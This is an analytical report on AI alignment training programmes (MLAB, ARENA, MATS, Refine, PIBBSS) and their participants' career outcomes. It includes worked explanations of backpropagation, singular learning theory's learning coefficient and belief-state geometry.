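Redwood Research had started work on the problem before Jones published. *Apply to the ML for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB) in Berkeley* announced a three-week course from Redwood and Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the web forum LessWrong. Applications closed eight days before Jones's post. The organisers planned for about 20 people and took 28 in January 2022.

Redwood Research's *Apply to the second ML for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB 2) in Berkeley* describes what those 28 people built. In the first week they wrote an image renderer to practice handling arrays of numbers, then built an image-recognition network layer by layer. They also wrote a small copy of PyTorch, focusing on backpropagation, the procedure networks use to learn from their errors.

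A model with a single adjustable number, *w*, is enough to show what that exercise involves. The model multiplies its input by *w*. Let *w* be 2, the input 3 and the correct answer 5. The model outputs 6, so its error is 1 and its loss, the square of the error, is also 1. The derivative of the loss with respect to *w* is

2 × (3*w* − 5) × 3 = 6.

The derivative is positive, so *w* is too high. Lowering it by a hundredth of the derivative gives 1.94. The model now outputs 5.82, and the loss falls to 0.67. A large language model has billions of such numbers, and each affects the output through a long series of operations. PyTorch therefore records every operation as the model runs, then works back through the record, applying the chain rule at each step. Participants had to write a simple version of this system.

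In the second week, participants built two language models from scratch, BERT and GPT-2, and trained them further on new text. The third week covered ways of splitting a model across processors, reinforcement learning and more interpretability, with an optional day on ELK, the problem from ARC's prize contest. A fourth week of projects was optional. Participants programmed in pairs for about eight hours a day, in addition to lectures and reading.

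The main course contained little about alignment, which surprised some people. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood, who designed it with Ned Ruggeri, thought that alignment experiments need basically the same skills as any other work with these models. He preferred small building exercises to reading papers or reproducing whole studies, because a learner finds out much sooner whether something works. If he is right about the skills, graduates were also qualified to make AI more capable, so the organisers had to select for motivation as well as ability.

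The Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator (ARENA), which runs in London, based its curriculum partly on Redwood's. It also drew on a deep-learning course by Jacob Hilton, the set theorist who joined ARC's permanent staff. ARENA's eighth course, from late May to late June 2026, began with an optional week on the basics of neural networks, which all but two participants took.

The next week was on interpretability. GPT-2 tends to continue the words "Ana and Ben sat down, and Ben passed the salt to" with "Ana", and participants learned to trace which parts of the network pick out the right name. Several participants got through only about half of that week's material. In the reinforcement-learning week, they built agents that learn from reward, then applied the same methods to language models. In the week on evaluations, they wrote test questions with the help of a language model and built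 their own AI agent. The last week was for a project and career advice.

Other organisers reuse ARENA's material. OAISI's *Alignment Research Bootcamp Oxford* advertised a two-week version for the summer of 2025. TARA's *Widening AI Safety's Talent Pipeline* describes a part-time course with Saturday sessions. The course's participants estimated, on average, a 41.8% chance of finishing ARENA's curriculum alone. Participants in the London course thought the whole curriculum would have taken them about ten weeks alone, roughly twice as long as the course. One said the course's main benefit was the structure and motivation to do the work at all.

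### Who came, and what it led to

ARENA had 33 participants in its fourth course, 28 in its fifth and 27 in its sixth. The figures for the seventh, in January and February 2026, and for the eighth come from impact reports by ARENA:

| | Seventh course | Eighth course |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | about 370 | 571 |
| Finished the course | 29 | 26 |
| Held or were pursuing a doctorate | 7 | 12 |
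| Working as software engineers when they joined | 7 | 1 |
| Confirmed full-time safety job at the end | 0 | 6 |
| In a hiring process at the end | 4 | 6 |

Between the two courses, applications rose by about half, while the number of software engineers in the intake fell almost to zero. Although the course was named for research engineers, by its eighth run it mainly taught academics and people already in the field. Eight participants came from safety work or another fellowship, and another eight were doctoral students.

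All six people with confirmed jobs had them before the course started, so ARENA did not lead to those jobs. Two of the six hiring processes came through the course or the office that hosts it. That is a modest result for a course with 22 applicants for every person who finished, but ARENA surveyed people on the last day, and some will have found jobs since. Its announcement of the eighth course mentions earlier participants who became engineers at METR, the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, a safety non-profit that grew out of MATS.

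ARENA relies on participants' own ratings as evidence that they learned something. On a ten-point scale, their average confidence that they could build an agent trained by PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, rose from 2.9 to 7.6. They probably could build one, but they had already done so as an exercise two weeks earlier, with teachers in the room.

Redwood's bootcamp led more directly to jobs. Redwood hired three of the 28 participants and made an offer to a fourth, who took a job outside alignment. About two-thirds of the participants were students who couldn't start work yet, so if all four offers went to the other nine or so, nearly half of that group got one. Redwood also hired three of the teaching assistants. The bootcamp served partly to assess job candidates, as MIRI's workshops had.

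These courses cost little compared with the salaries of the people they train. Open Philanthropy's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator* (2025) records that the funder, now called Coefficient Giving, granted ARENA £817,200 (about $1 million). ARENA counts its seventh course as part of its 2025 grant period. If the grant paid for that course and the two before it, which had 84 participants in total across the three, it came to about £9,700 per participant. MATS lasts longer and costs more. In the summer of 2026, it gave each fellow a $15,000 stipend and a $12,000 computing budget, as well as housing, meals and travel.

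### What MATS's alumni did next

MATS has followed its alumni for longer than ARENA has. In the first half of 2024, MATS surveyed people from its first four programmes, and 72 replied. Of these, 78% were doing alignment research, 49% in jobs or internships and 29% independently. Only one respondent (1.4%) worked on making AI more capable.

The response rate was 46%, so there were about 157 alumni, and 85 of them didn't reply. The 78% of respondents who were doing alignment research amounts to 56 people. The share among all alumni was therefore between 36%, if none of the 85 were doing alignment research, and 90%, if all of them were. If they were half as likely as the respondents to be doing it, the share was 57%.

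The true figure is more likely to be in the lower half of that range than it would be if people had failed to reply at random. Someone with a job in alignment is probably still in touch with MATS and glad to report it, while someone who went back to an unrelated job has less reason to answer. The survey contains a small example of this. Two alumni who replied in September 2024, too late for the published statistics, had also ticked the box for capabilities work. Including them would have raised the number who ticked it from one to three, though one of the three described a start-up programme meant to help safety.

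The official figure has since been 80%. MATS reported it for alumni who had graduated before 2025 in its call for the ninth programme, and by 2026 reported it for alumni in general on its home page, with over 527 people trained. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, because the newer one includes AI security and other safety work as well as alignment research.

Another survey, in the third quarter of 2025, had 123 respondents. An analysis for MATS describes it as opt-in and heavily skewed towards engaged and successful alumni, and treats its results as an upper bound.

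Christopher Clay avoided relying on replies by using LinkedIn. For *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* he collected 647 profiles from nine fellowships, 218 of them from MATS, and found that about 80% of the fellows still worked in AI safety. He estimated that another 4.5% worked at the leading AI companies outside their safety teams. He had no formal definition of safety work and judged by eye. His sample also included only people who list their fellowship on LinkedIn, and someone who has left the field may well remove it. Still, his result agrees with MATS's, which makes a true figure near 36% hard to believe.

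The share doing independent research matters more for hiring. In the 2024 survey, it was 21 of the 56 people in alignment. Some of them surely preferred to work alone, but one alumnus had been applying for safety jobs for years and found short grants too stressful. MATS found that 33% of the scholars who stayed on for the spring 2024 extension of its winter 2023–24 programme were doing independent research about five months later. Apparently, not everyone with three months or more of supervised research was finding a post.

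### Mathematicians and physicists who became experimenters

Jones's estimate of a few months was for engineers who didn't know machine learning. Mathematicians usually lack software engineering experience instead. They can follow the derivation of backpropagation in an hour, but may never have worked on a program that ten other people were changing at the same time. According to Jones, software engineering takes longer to learn than machine learning.

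Some people trained in other fields have moved into machine learning. Hilton moved from set theory to machine learning at OpenAI before returning to theory at ARC. Joseph Bloom has a double degree in statistics and computational biology, and his mentor at MATS was Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind. According to MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*, Bloom is now head of model transparency at the UK's AI Security Institute, where he works on interpretability. He also maintained TransformerLens, a library for examining language models, which ARENA uses in its interpretability week, and wrote another library, SAE Lens. Maintaining code that other researchers depend on is very close to what Jones's test requires.

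Others with similar training do neither experiments nor theory. Naci Cankaya has a master's degree in physics and works at MIRI on how to verify that countries keep to AI agreements. Ryan Kidd finished a physics doctorate in 2022 and became co-director of MATS. Thomas Larsen was teaching himself infra-Bayesianism because he liked mathematics. It is a mathematical theory of how an agent should learn and decide when it can't describe the world exactly. He studied under theorists at MATS and went to MIRI, then left to found a group that lobbies for AI safety.

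These are individual careers, mostly taken from a MATS promotional page, so they can't be used to estimate a rate. But a mathematician or physicist who finds a technical post in alignment most likely becomes an experimenter, because there are more experimental posts than theoretical ones. McAleese's narrow count included 12 full-time theorists among 604 people. Even if all 12 came from mathematics or physics, a few dozen people with that training in the rest of the field would outnumber them.

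Newcomers also get more help becoming experimenters than becoming theorists. A doctoral student in particle physics can spend five weeks at ARENA, where she can see when her program fails, and leave with a project to show employers. No course of that length could show her whether she can judge which definitions of "agency" are worth pursuing.

MATS's selection process also favored engineering over mathematics. In choosing fellows for the summer of 2026, MATS used language models to grade applicants to its empirical track. Research skills counted for 50% of the score, technical execution for 35% and soft skills for 15%. Technical execution was 50% machine-learning engineering, 30% software engineering and 20% mathematics, so mathematics made up only 7% of the total score. MATS also multiplied the research skills score by 0.6 if the applicant's experience was distant from the mentor's subject,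 or by 0.85 if it was adjacent.

An imaginary number theorist scores 9 out of 10 for research, 10 for mathematics, 3 for machine-learning engineering, 4 for software engineering and 7 for soft skills. With the penalty for distant experience, her total is 5.4. Another year of excellent mathematics might raise her research score to 10 and her total to 5.7. If she instead spent a few months on a course and an interpretability project, her machine-learning score would rise to 6 and her software score to 5, and her experience would count as adjacent. Her total would then be just over 7. MATS has a separate theory track, but a mathematician who wants to keep both options open has a clear reason to learn PyTorch.

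### Beginners and senior engineers

The courses produced people with the basic skills, and by 2026 there seemed to be more of these people than jobs. The 26 people who finished ARENA's eighth course had passed a coding test and an interview. At the end of the course, eight were applying for safety jobs and five more intended to. ARENA had called the job market "highly competitive" after its seventh course. These graduates are held back by a shortage of jobs, or of people with time to supervise them.

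It is doubtful that the engineers Jones wanted also became easier to find. Every engineer at Anthropic in 2021 had been a great software engineer before joining, so the company was recruiting for the skill rather than teaching it. The bootcamps don't teach it either. A participant's small copy of PyTorch has one user, who loses an afternoon if it breaks, while PyTorch itself has to keep working for many people on many kinds of hardware. One MATS alumnus who had been a machine-learning engineer thought he might have improved more as an engineer by staying in his old job, where the technical problems were harder.

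*Any recommendation to the juniors on where/how to gain career capital*, from the Effective Altruism Forum, describes two kinds of job for people trying to enter a leading AI company. Research jobs involve testing ideas, while implementation jobs involve adding a safety measure to the product without making the model worse at following instructions, writing code or stating facts. Companies want senior engineers with years in industry for the implementation jobs, and fill them largely from their own staff, who already know the systems. Outsiders can't practise this work because no fellowship has such a system to practise on.

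That description fits what Jones wrote and the rise in Anthropic's advertised pay for alignment engineers, but it is not a count, and competition from the rest of the industry could also explain the pay. AI coding agents may change which skills are scarce, and working with them was among the curriculum additions that ARENA's latest participants requested most often. For now, a safety group that needs someone to maintain a large codebase still has to hire from the software industry or another AI company, or take on a junior engineer and wait several years.

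## Refine and PIBBSS: training people from other fields

Refine and the PIBBSS fellowship both began in the summer of 2022. They aimed to turn people with unusual backgrounds into conceptual researchers, who look for new ways to understand the alignment problem. This task was less definite than that of ARENA and Redwood, which taught skills their teachers already had. Refine ran once, and its organiser judged that it had missed its target. The PIBBSS fellowship was still recruiting in 2026.

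### The theory behind Refine

Adam Shimi ran Refine at Conjecture, an alignment research company with offices in London. He explained his reasoning in Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022). No existing approach looked to him like a full solution, and he thought hard scientific problems had often been solved through many partial attempts from different directions rather than by one genius. He concluded that alignment needed more conceptual researchers and more variety among them.

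Shimi saw three obstacles. First, newcomers mostly learned from established researchers and absorbed their assumptions about what the problem is. Someone who learns the subject at ARC, for example, may come to see alignment as getting honest reports out of a model, and then struggle to see it any other way. Second, many people believed, wrongly in his view, that they first had to read all the literature, master mathematics and philosophy, or know machine learning. Third, people who started alone got almost no feedback.

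Shimi's answer was Refine, an incubator modelled on Y Combinator, which helps founders develop start-ups. MATS gives each newcomer a mentor who already has a research agenda, whereas Refine's participants discussed their ideas with Shimi, a generalist who tried to find the merits and faults of almost any approach. This arrangement also worked around a shortage of supervision, because it took up little of established researchers' time.

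Shimi looked first for resourcefulness, then for access to strange ideas, and only then for an understanding of alignment. The Long-Term Future Fund, a grant-maker, paid for the programme, and participants received a stipend, travel and housing. They met from August to October 2022, first in France and then in London.

The first two weeks covered the history and philosophy of science and how people can learn about AI systems that don't exist yet. For the next ten weeks, each participant proposed an idea and went through its assumptions and limits with Shimi, who also looked for anything useful in ideas that were wrong. If the discussion opened a promising question, the participant pursued it. Otherwise they wrote up the idea and began another. The group published around 25 posts on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research. Ruby and Bagiński's list in *Refine* includes a post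 by Chin Ze Shen on treating AI safety as an engineering safety problem and one by Paul Bricman on testing alignment proposals against risk scenarios.

The other participants were Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, Tamsin Leake and Linda Linsefors. None of the five was British or American, which was unusual for the field, but only one was fairly new to alignment. Two had already been deeply involved in it, and two had thought about it a lot on their own.

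### What became of the five participants

Shimi gave his verdict a few weeks after the programme ended, in Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine*. He had wanted researchers with "their own radically different agendas", comparable to people like Christiano. He listed the outcomes without saying whose they were:

| Participants | Situation after Refine |
|---|---|
| 2 | Pursuing their own research ideas, which were not radically different from established ones |
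| 1 | Still working out a research idea |
| 1 | Had found a neglected way to help the field grow |
| 1 | Felt a need for more training before working on alignment directly |

Shimi scored this as zero out of five by his original standard. Every participant said in an exit survey that they would highly recommend the programme, and several alignment researchers told him that the group understood the problem deeply. He pointed out that some participants already had that understanding when they arrived, and that feedback from other researchers was negative.

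Shimi blamed his own choices for most of the shortfall. He had advertised on websites and chat groups for effective altruists and rationalists, so he had no real chance of recruiting a linguist or a sociologist. He thought independent researchers had to be keen to start at once, able to cope with the emotional and financial strain, and able to produce their own ideas and learn from mistakes. Each of the five needed to improve in at least one of these areas. He also wished he had spent more of the early weeks on the state of the field and on finding flaws in existing accounts of the problem.

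Refine was therefore a poor test of the theory that unusual backgrounds yield new agendas, because most of its participants came from the usual places. Five participants were also too few to support a conclusion. Even if each had a 20% chance of founding a new agenda, an extraordinary rate for a three-month programme, there would be a 33% chance (0.8⁵) that none of them did. Founding an agenda was also a demanding target, since Shallow Review counted only about 70 in the whole field in 2025, and few of their founders can have gone from first idea to working programme in twelve weeks.

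Shimi planned no second cohort. He thought that running one properly would take much more effort, that MATS was by then training conceptual researchers well, and that his own team's research was more neglected. He had also come to doubt the programme's aim, arguing that recruiting people to find new directions leaves the hardest question, what would actually solve alignment, to the next generation. He didn't mention a lack of money or applicants. Refine ended mainly because the one person who supervised everyone preferred to do research, so a shortage of supervision can arise even in a programme meant to avoid it.

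Gietelink Oldenziel's later career shows why an early verdict can mislead. He didn't found a radically new agenda during Refine, but according to PIBBSS he later helped to start one by bringing the mathematician Daniel Murfet into AI safety. He also became director of strategy and outreach at Timaeus, which works on singular learning theory, and joined the board of PIBBSS.

### How the PIBBSS fellowship works

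Nora Ammann and a colleague who goes by TJ founded PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems) in 2021. The organisation now calls itself Principles of Intelligence, or PrincInt, but the fellowship keeps the old name. The founders reasoned that neuroscientists, evolutionary biologists, economists and philosophers already study intelligent behaviour, and that some of what these researchers know should apply to AI.

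The PIBBSS fellowship lasts three months. Fellows typically have a doctorate or are well on the way to one, and each works with an experienced alignment researcher on a project that joins their two subjects. They also attend talks and retreats, and the early cohorts first spent several weeks reading about AI risk together. Since 2023, fellows have presented their results at a closing symposium. PIBBSS accepts that mentors' assumptions will influence fellows in return for expert guidance, whereas Refine kept those assumptions away from newcomers.

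In its first year, PIBBSS received 121 applications. The organisers gave about 60 people a work task, interviewed about 40 and ended up with 20 fellows. Roughly five came from philosophy, four from physics and the study of complex systems, four from neuroscience and cognitive science, and three from biology. The rest came from economics, chemistry and computational social science. Six fellows had almost no previous exposure to AI risk, and another ten had heard of it but had not followed the technical discussion.

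PIBBSS therefore reached outsiders much better than Refine did. But it had little success with legal and political theorists, and Shimi noticed that, like his own programme, it struggled with the fields furthest from alignment.

Eleven of the 20 fellows worked on agent foundations, complex systems or the nature of minds, and about half of those projects gained momentum. Another five tried to apply their own fields to the foundations of present-day machine learning. Those projects varied more, and mentors were less excited about the results. The fellows whose projects went well tended to already know some machine learning.

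PIBBSS attributed this to vocabulary. A philosopher who studies rational choice already uses terms like "preference" and "belief" much as an agent-foundations researcher does. An evolutionary biologist who wants to explain how a neural network learns has to decide what corresponds to a population, to inheritance and to fitness. Standard training adjusts a single network step by step, with no population of competing networks, so the comparison may fail before it produces a prediction. To find out whether it does, the biologist needs to know in some detail how training works, and PIBBSS admitted that it hadn't taught this well enough.

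### Three summers compared

The organisers published a retrospective after each of the first three summers:

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fellows | 20 | 18 | 12 |
| Mentors | 14 | 11 | At least 9 |
| Location | Remote, with an optional stay in Prague | Half remote, half in Prague | London |
| Research experience | Graduate level or equivalent | About three years more, on average | Higher again |
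| Mentors' opinions | 8 of 10 called it an equally good or better use of their time | Favourable comments, no figures | 6 of 8 rated outcomes 7 out of 10 or higher |

PIBBSS gave the number of applicants only for 2022, so it is impossible to tell whether the fellowship became harder to get into.

The main problem in 2022 was that fellows produced little that others could read. PIBBSS thought six to ten of the 20 had made interesting progress, but many were academics who preferred to save their results for a journal paper. PIBBSS's *Retrospective* on 2023 says the programme responded by requiring three written reports and holding the symposium. The organisers were much happier with that year's research.

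The typical fellow in 2023 was a postdoc or close to finishing a doctorate. One fellow, Martín Soto, looked for an algorithm for "updateless" decisions, in which an agent follows the policy it would have chosen before learning certain facts. The algorithm he found had many of the properties he wanted but lacked some important ones. His mentor, Abram Demski, then at MIRI, gave him a 20% chance of clearly surpassing everyone else in alignment. Another fellow, the law professor Gabriel Weil, worked out how liability law could make AI developers pay for the risks they create.

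By 2024, PIBBSS saw greater seniority among its fellows, more research ready for publication and more work on present-day models. The project descriptions support the last point. About five of the 18 fellows in 2023 and six of the 12 in 2024 worked on language models, though with cohorts this small, a couple of projects either way would change the comparison. Some fellows still worked on theory. Magdalena Wache, for example, developed a mathematical account of how causes at one level of description relate to causes at another. One of the 12 fellows, Shaun Raviv, was a journalist preparing to write about AI safety.

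The mentors' ratings for 2024 are good, but they don't show whether the fellowship improved, because PIBBSS asked mentors only about the use of their time in 2022 and added a question about outcomes in 2024. Mentors were also judging projects they had helped to choose and supervise, and only eight gave a rating. One mentor's remark is more informative because it compares a fellow's work with other people's. The mentor called it "a 70th percentile paper" in interpretability, which is not a breakthrough but is respectable for three months' work by someone new to the subject.

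In a comment on PIBBSS's appeal for donations, Ryan Kidd of MATS warned that PIBBSS seemed to be moving from speculative basic research towards mainstream interpretability. He wrote that this might attract funding but considered it a mistake, because the field needed somewhere for "weird ideas". A former fellowship lead, who posts as clem_acs, also favours speculative research but thinks it benefits greatly from close contact with experiments.

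PIBBSS found that senior theorists often struggled to enter alignment because they had never done machine-learning engineering, so it began pairing its longer-term researchers with experienced engineers. Its 2024 retrospective still listed more technical support for experiments among the things to improve, so a lack of engineers was partly holding back this programme for theorists.

### Money and growth since 2024

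PIBBSS estimated that one more fellow would cost about $30,000. In late 2024 it was seeking $3 million, enough for a fellowship of 20 people, about seven technical staff and 18 months of operations. A budget of $1.2 million would have covered only ten fellows. Austin Chen of Manifund, the website that hosted the appeal, did a quick search and found that PIBBSS had received $240,000 from Open Philanthropy and $186,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2023. Another supporter, Gavin Leech, understood that PIBBSS usually had less than a year's funding available.

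Money seems to have limited the fellowship more than a lack of candidates did. The organisers dropped the closing retreat in 2024 to save money and couldn't announce the 2025 round until they had secured funding. Mentors were also scarce. In 2023, a handful of fellows worked without one, which PIBBSS considered a reasonable way to ease the shortage if the fellow could clearly work independently.

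PrincInt doesn't seem to have published comparable retrospectives for 2025 or 2026, but it has evidently found the money to expand. It offered its summer 2026 fellows $4,000 a month and help with housing in London. PIBBSS then announced its first winter fellowship, for about 20 people in Cape Town from November 2026, with a stipend of $3,000 a month, accommodation and a return flight. It invited applications from linguistics, media studies and the humanities in general, as well as mathematics and the natural sciences. In the NCSES figures, the median new mathematics postdoc earns about $5,800 a month, so a researcher who gives up a salary to take part may lose money.

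By mid-2026 the fellowship had more than 73 alumni. A copy of PrincInt's home page, *Connecting scientists*, describes 73 alumni as "placed in government, AI safety labs, and universities". The first three cohorts had 50 fellows in total, and one more of the usual size would bring that to about 70, so the 73 are probably nearly everyone who had finished. They include people who returned to universities where they already worked. The number therefore measures how many people PrincInt has trained rather than how many it has moved into alignment.

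### Three fellows from 2024

Yevgeny Liokumovich was already an assistant professor of mathematics at the University of Toronto when he became a fellow. His speciality is geometric analysis, and his project was in singular learning theory. It concerned the *free energy*, a score that combines how badly a statistical model fits the data with how complex it is, so that lower is better. For *n* data points the free energy is roughly

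*nL* + *λ* ln *n* + *c*,

where *L* is the model's average error, *λ* measures its complexity and *c* doesn't grow with *n*. (The full formula has another term, which grows extremely slowly.) Watanabe showed how the formula works for models like neural networks, in which many different settings of the parameters can produce the same behaviour.

It is tempting to ignore *c*, because the other terms eventually outgrow it. But suppose two models fit the data equally well. The first has *λ* = 1 and *c* = 5, and the second has *λ* = 1.5 and *c* = 0. These are their scores without the shared term *nL*:

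| Data points | First model | Second model | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 11.9 | 10.4 | Second |
| 1,000,000 | 18.8 | 20.7 | First |

Someone who left out *c* would choose the first model both times and be wrong for the smaller data set. Liokumovich derived terms of this kind. He also extended the Jeffreys prior, a standard rule for weighting parameter settings before seeing any data. In its usual form, it gives no weight to the singular settings that matter most in Watanabe's theory.

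His work was purely theoretical, and he has continued in the area. In September 2026 he was still at Toronto and was giving a lecture series, "Mathematics for AI Safety", at the Fields Institute, a mathematics research centre in the city (*Lecture 02*, 2026; *Lecture 05*, 2026). During the fellowship he had also planned to direct his own students towards the subject. If he does, one fellowship place will have produced a supervisor, one of the scarcest kinds of people in the field. He is also the kind of university mathematician whom McAleese's head count may have missed.

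Matthew Clarke came from cancer research. According to his profile, he wrote his doctorate at Cambridge on using network models to find better combinations of breast-cancer treatments, then worked as a postdoc at University College London. His fellowship project was about sparse autoencoders, separate networks that interpretability researchers use to rewrite a language model's internal activity as a short list of active "features", chosen from thousands. Researchers hope that each feature has one meaning, so that they can study the features one at a time.

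In *Features that Fire Together Wire Together*, Clarke (2024) examined which features tend to be active together. Two independent features that are each active 1% of the time would coincide about once in 10,000 cases, but he found that some features occur together far more often than most. His examples include groups that jointly represent days of the week or positions in a web address. He suggests that researchers may need to interpret such features as a group.

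PIBBSS wrote that this challenged basic assumptions about sparse autoencoders. Clarke's own conclusion became milder. In a write-up that refers to his symposium talk, *SAE Latent Co-occurrence*, he reports that most features can still be understood independently and that the groups are smaller and rarer in larger autoencoders. The effect may therefore matter mainly in small ones.

Clarke has stayed with this empirical work. After the fellowship, he, Bhatnagar and Joseph Bloom, the interpretability researcher who trained at MATS, sought money on Manifund to continue the project. Clarke's website has since listed him as a visiting associate at UCL and a research fellow at SPAR, a programme for AI safety projects. He has changed fields after ten years in cancer modelling, but neither position sounds permanent.

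Agustín Martinez Suñé had a doctorate in computer science. He combined agents built from language models with automated planning, in which software searches for a sequence of actions using a formal description of what each action requires and changes. For example, an office agent might need to free disk space. If the description requires a file to have a backup before it is deleted, the planner can reject a plan that breaks this rule, however sensible the language model made the plan sound. The guarantee depends on an accurate description, so it would fail if the record of which files have backups were wrong.

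Martinez Suñé is now a postdoctoral researcher at Oxford. PIBBSS attributes the postdoc offer directly to its fellowship, and he says the fellowship played a key role in his move into AI safety. His project falls between theory and experiment because it applies formal methods to current language models.

The organisers named all three men among their six highlights of 2024, so their careers show what the fellowship can achieve rather than what usually happens. Even so, none of them went to an institute for alignment theory. Liokumovich and Martinez Suñé have university posts, and Clarke does experiments.

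### Would they have come anyway?

PIBBSS judged that its first fellowship had made a significant difference to 12 of the 20 fellows, mainly because many had known little about alignment before. That is a reasonable basis for the estimate, but people who apply to an AI safety fellowship are already curious about AI safety. Eleni Angelou, a philosopher from the 2023 cohort, has since moved into interpretability. In *Technical*, on her website, she dates her interest in technical AI safety to 2021, two years before the fellowship, so the fellowship may have helped her change careers but didn't start the change.

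A better estimate would need a comparison group, such as the people PIBBSS interviewed but didn't take. In 2022 it interviewed about 40 people and took 20. If, for example, ten of the fellows and three of the other finalists were working on alignment a few years later, some of the difference could be credited to the fellowship, but not all of it, because the organisers presumably picked the more promising half.

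It is also unclear what counts as a career change for established academics. Weil is still a law professor, but he now works on AI liability. Daniel Herrmann, a fellow in 2022, is an assistant professor of philosophy who says the fellowship still influences how he thinks about his work. Counting only alumni who joined a safety organisation would miss both of them, but counting everyone who did a project would include people who never returned to the subject.

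Kidd's opinion of PIBBSS is partly independent, since he runs a different programme but gave PIBBSS $25,000. He thought it had a decent record of helping experienced academics apply their skills to AI safety, and named Soto, Weil and Adam Shai as highlights. Shai, a neuroscientist with more than ten years' research experience, came closest to the kind of researcher Refine was meant to produce. He developed a new approach to interpretability and founded Simplex, but he did so in PIBBSS's affiliate programme, which supports established researchers for six months or more, rather than in the summer fellowship.

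Shai's case suggests that three months is too short to produce a new agenda. Kidd, drawing on his experience at MATS, similarly thought that training a Connector, someone who links theory to experiments and can start an agenda, would ideally take 12 to 24 months. PrincInt has since begun to offer positions of that length. It and the Fields Institute advertised two-year postdocs in the mathematics of interpretability, starting in 2026 and paying 70,000 to 90,000 Canadian dollars a year.

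## Timaeus, Simplex and Iliad: agendas built by mathematicians and physicists

Adam Shai and his co-founder, the physicist Paul Riechers, took the mathematics behind Simplex from computational mechanics, which Filan (2024), in *Adam Shai and Paul Riechers on Computational Mechanics*, describes as a sub-field of physics that studies how to predict random processes. Timaeus likewise built its agenda on singular learning theory, which Watanabe had already developed for statistics. Both theories came with definitions, theorems and open questions, so Timaeus and Simplex could also use people who were good at a kind of mathematics that universities already taught, while MIRI needed mathematicians who could turn a vague worry into a problem.

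### When many settings give the same model

The usual score for comparing statistical models includes a penalty for complexity, as does the free energy that Liokumovich studied during his PIBBSS fellowship. For a model with *d* parameters and *n* data points, the penalty is (*d*/2) ln *n*. The derivation assumes that one setting of the parameters fits best and that the error rises in every direction away from it, like the sides of a bowl.

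Neural networks break this assumption. Suppose a model multiplies its input by *a* and then by *b*, and the right answer is always six times the input. Setting *a* = 2 and *b* = 3 works, but so do 1 and 6, or 12 and one-half. The best settings form a curve instead of a point, and moving along the curve changes both parameters without changing the error. The standard derivation divides by a number that combines the steepness of the bowl in all directions. Because one direction here is flat, that number is zero and the derivation fails. Statisticians call such models *singular*. Many large networks have many of these flat directions, because doubling the parameters leading into a unit and halving those leading out of it doesn't affect the output.

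Watanabe replaced *d*/2 with the *learning coefficient*, which is the *λ* in the free-energy formula. It measures how fast the set of nearly perfect settings shrinks as one gets stricter about what counts as nearly perfect. Suppose we accept any setting whose loss is within *ε* of the minimum. If the volume of acceptable settings shrinks in proportion to *ε* to the power *λ*, the learning coefficient is *λ*. (In some cases there is also a logarithmic factor.)

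Two models with a single parameter *w* show the difference. The first has loss *w*² and the second has loss *w*⁴, so both are best at *w* = 0. In the first, the loss stays below *ε* when *w* is between −*ε*^(1/2) and *ε*^(1/2), a range of width 2*ε*^(1/2), so *λ* = 1/2. In the second, the range has width 2*ε*^(1/4), so *λ* = 1/4.

| Largest acceptable loss, *ε* | Width for *w*² | Width for *w*⁴ |
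|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.63 |
| 0.0001 | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| 0.000001 | 0.002 | 0.063 |

When the standard becomes a hundred times stricter, the first range shrinks to a tenth of its width and the second only to about a third. The two models have the same number of parameters, so the usual penalty is the same for both, but with a million data points *λ* ln *n* is 6.9 for the first and 3.5 for the second. If the models are otherwise equal, a Bayesian statistician should favour the second, flatter model by about 32 to 1. The model with *a* and *b* has two parameters, which would normally give a coefficient of 1, but its coefficient is 1/2 because only one direction raises the error.

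### How Timaeus studies training

The formula also predicts that the best solution can change suddenly as data accumulate. For example, a network might be able to settle on either a rough solution, with *λ* = 1 and an average error of 0.01, or an exact one, with *λ* = 5 and no error. Lower scores are better. With 1,000 data points, the rough solution wins, scoring 10 + 6.9 = 16.9 against 34.5. With 10,000 points, the exact solution wins, scoring 46 against 109. The switch happens at about 3,200 points.

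Timaeus's researchers look for similar transitions during training. Nobody can calculate the volume of good settings for a network with millions of parameters, so they estimate *λ* by random sampling. They start at the network's current setting, change the parameters at random with a pull back towards low loss, and record the average rise in loss. Multiplying that rise by the strength of the pull gives *λ*. With a pull of 100, for example, the average rise is 0.005 for *w*² and 0.0025 for *w*⁴, which recovers the values 1/2 and 1/4.

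Lau and colleagues introduced this estimate in August 2023, in the earliest paper listed on Timaeus's *Latest News*. In a February 2024 paper, Hoogland and colleagues applied it throughout the training of small transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models. The coefficient changed in stages that roughly matched changes in what the network could do. A small language model first learned which word tends to follow another, then longer phrases, and later how to continue a passage it had already seen once.

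By 2026 Timaeus had two main programmes. In *spectroscopy*, researchers slightly change the mix of data and measure how each part of a network responds. A part that reacts strongly to a little more computer code, for instance, probably has something to do with code. In *patterning*, they do the reverse, choosing a structure to strengthen or weaken and then working out which training examples should count for more. Timaeus has also applied its methods to more immediate problems, such as correcting biases in reward models, the networks that score a language model's answers during training.

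### Belief states inside a transformer

Simplex asks what a network must keep track of to predict well. For example, a machine might have three hidden states, 1, 2 and 3, and print one letter at a time. In state 1 it prints A 80% of the time and B or C 10% each. In the same way, it mostly prints B in state 2 and C in state 3. After each letter, the machine has a 90% chance of staying in its state and a 5% chance of moving to each of the others.

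An observer who sees only the letters can't know the state but can keep a list of three probabilities, called a *belief state*:

| Letters so far | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| A | 0.73 | 0.135 | 0.135 |
| A, B | 0.37 | 0.52 | 0.11 |

The three probabilities add up to one, so each belief state is a point in a triangle. Every new letter moves the point according to Bayes' rule. Each letter maps the set of possible points onto a smaller, distorted copy of itself, so the points for all possible sequences can form a fractal.

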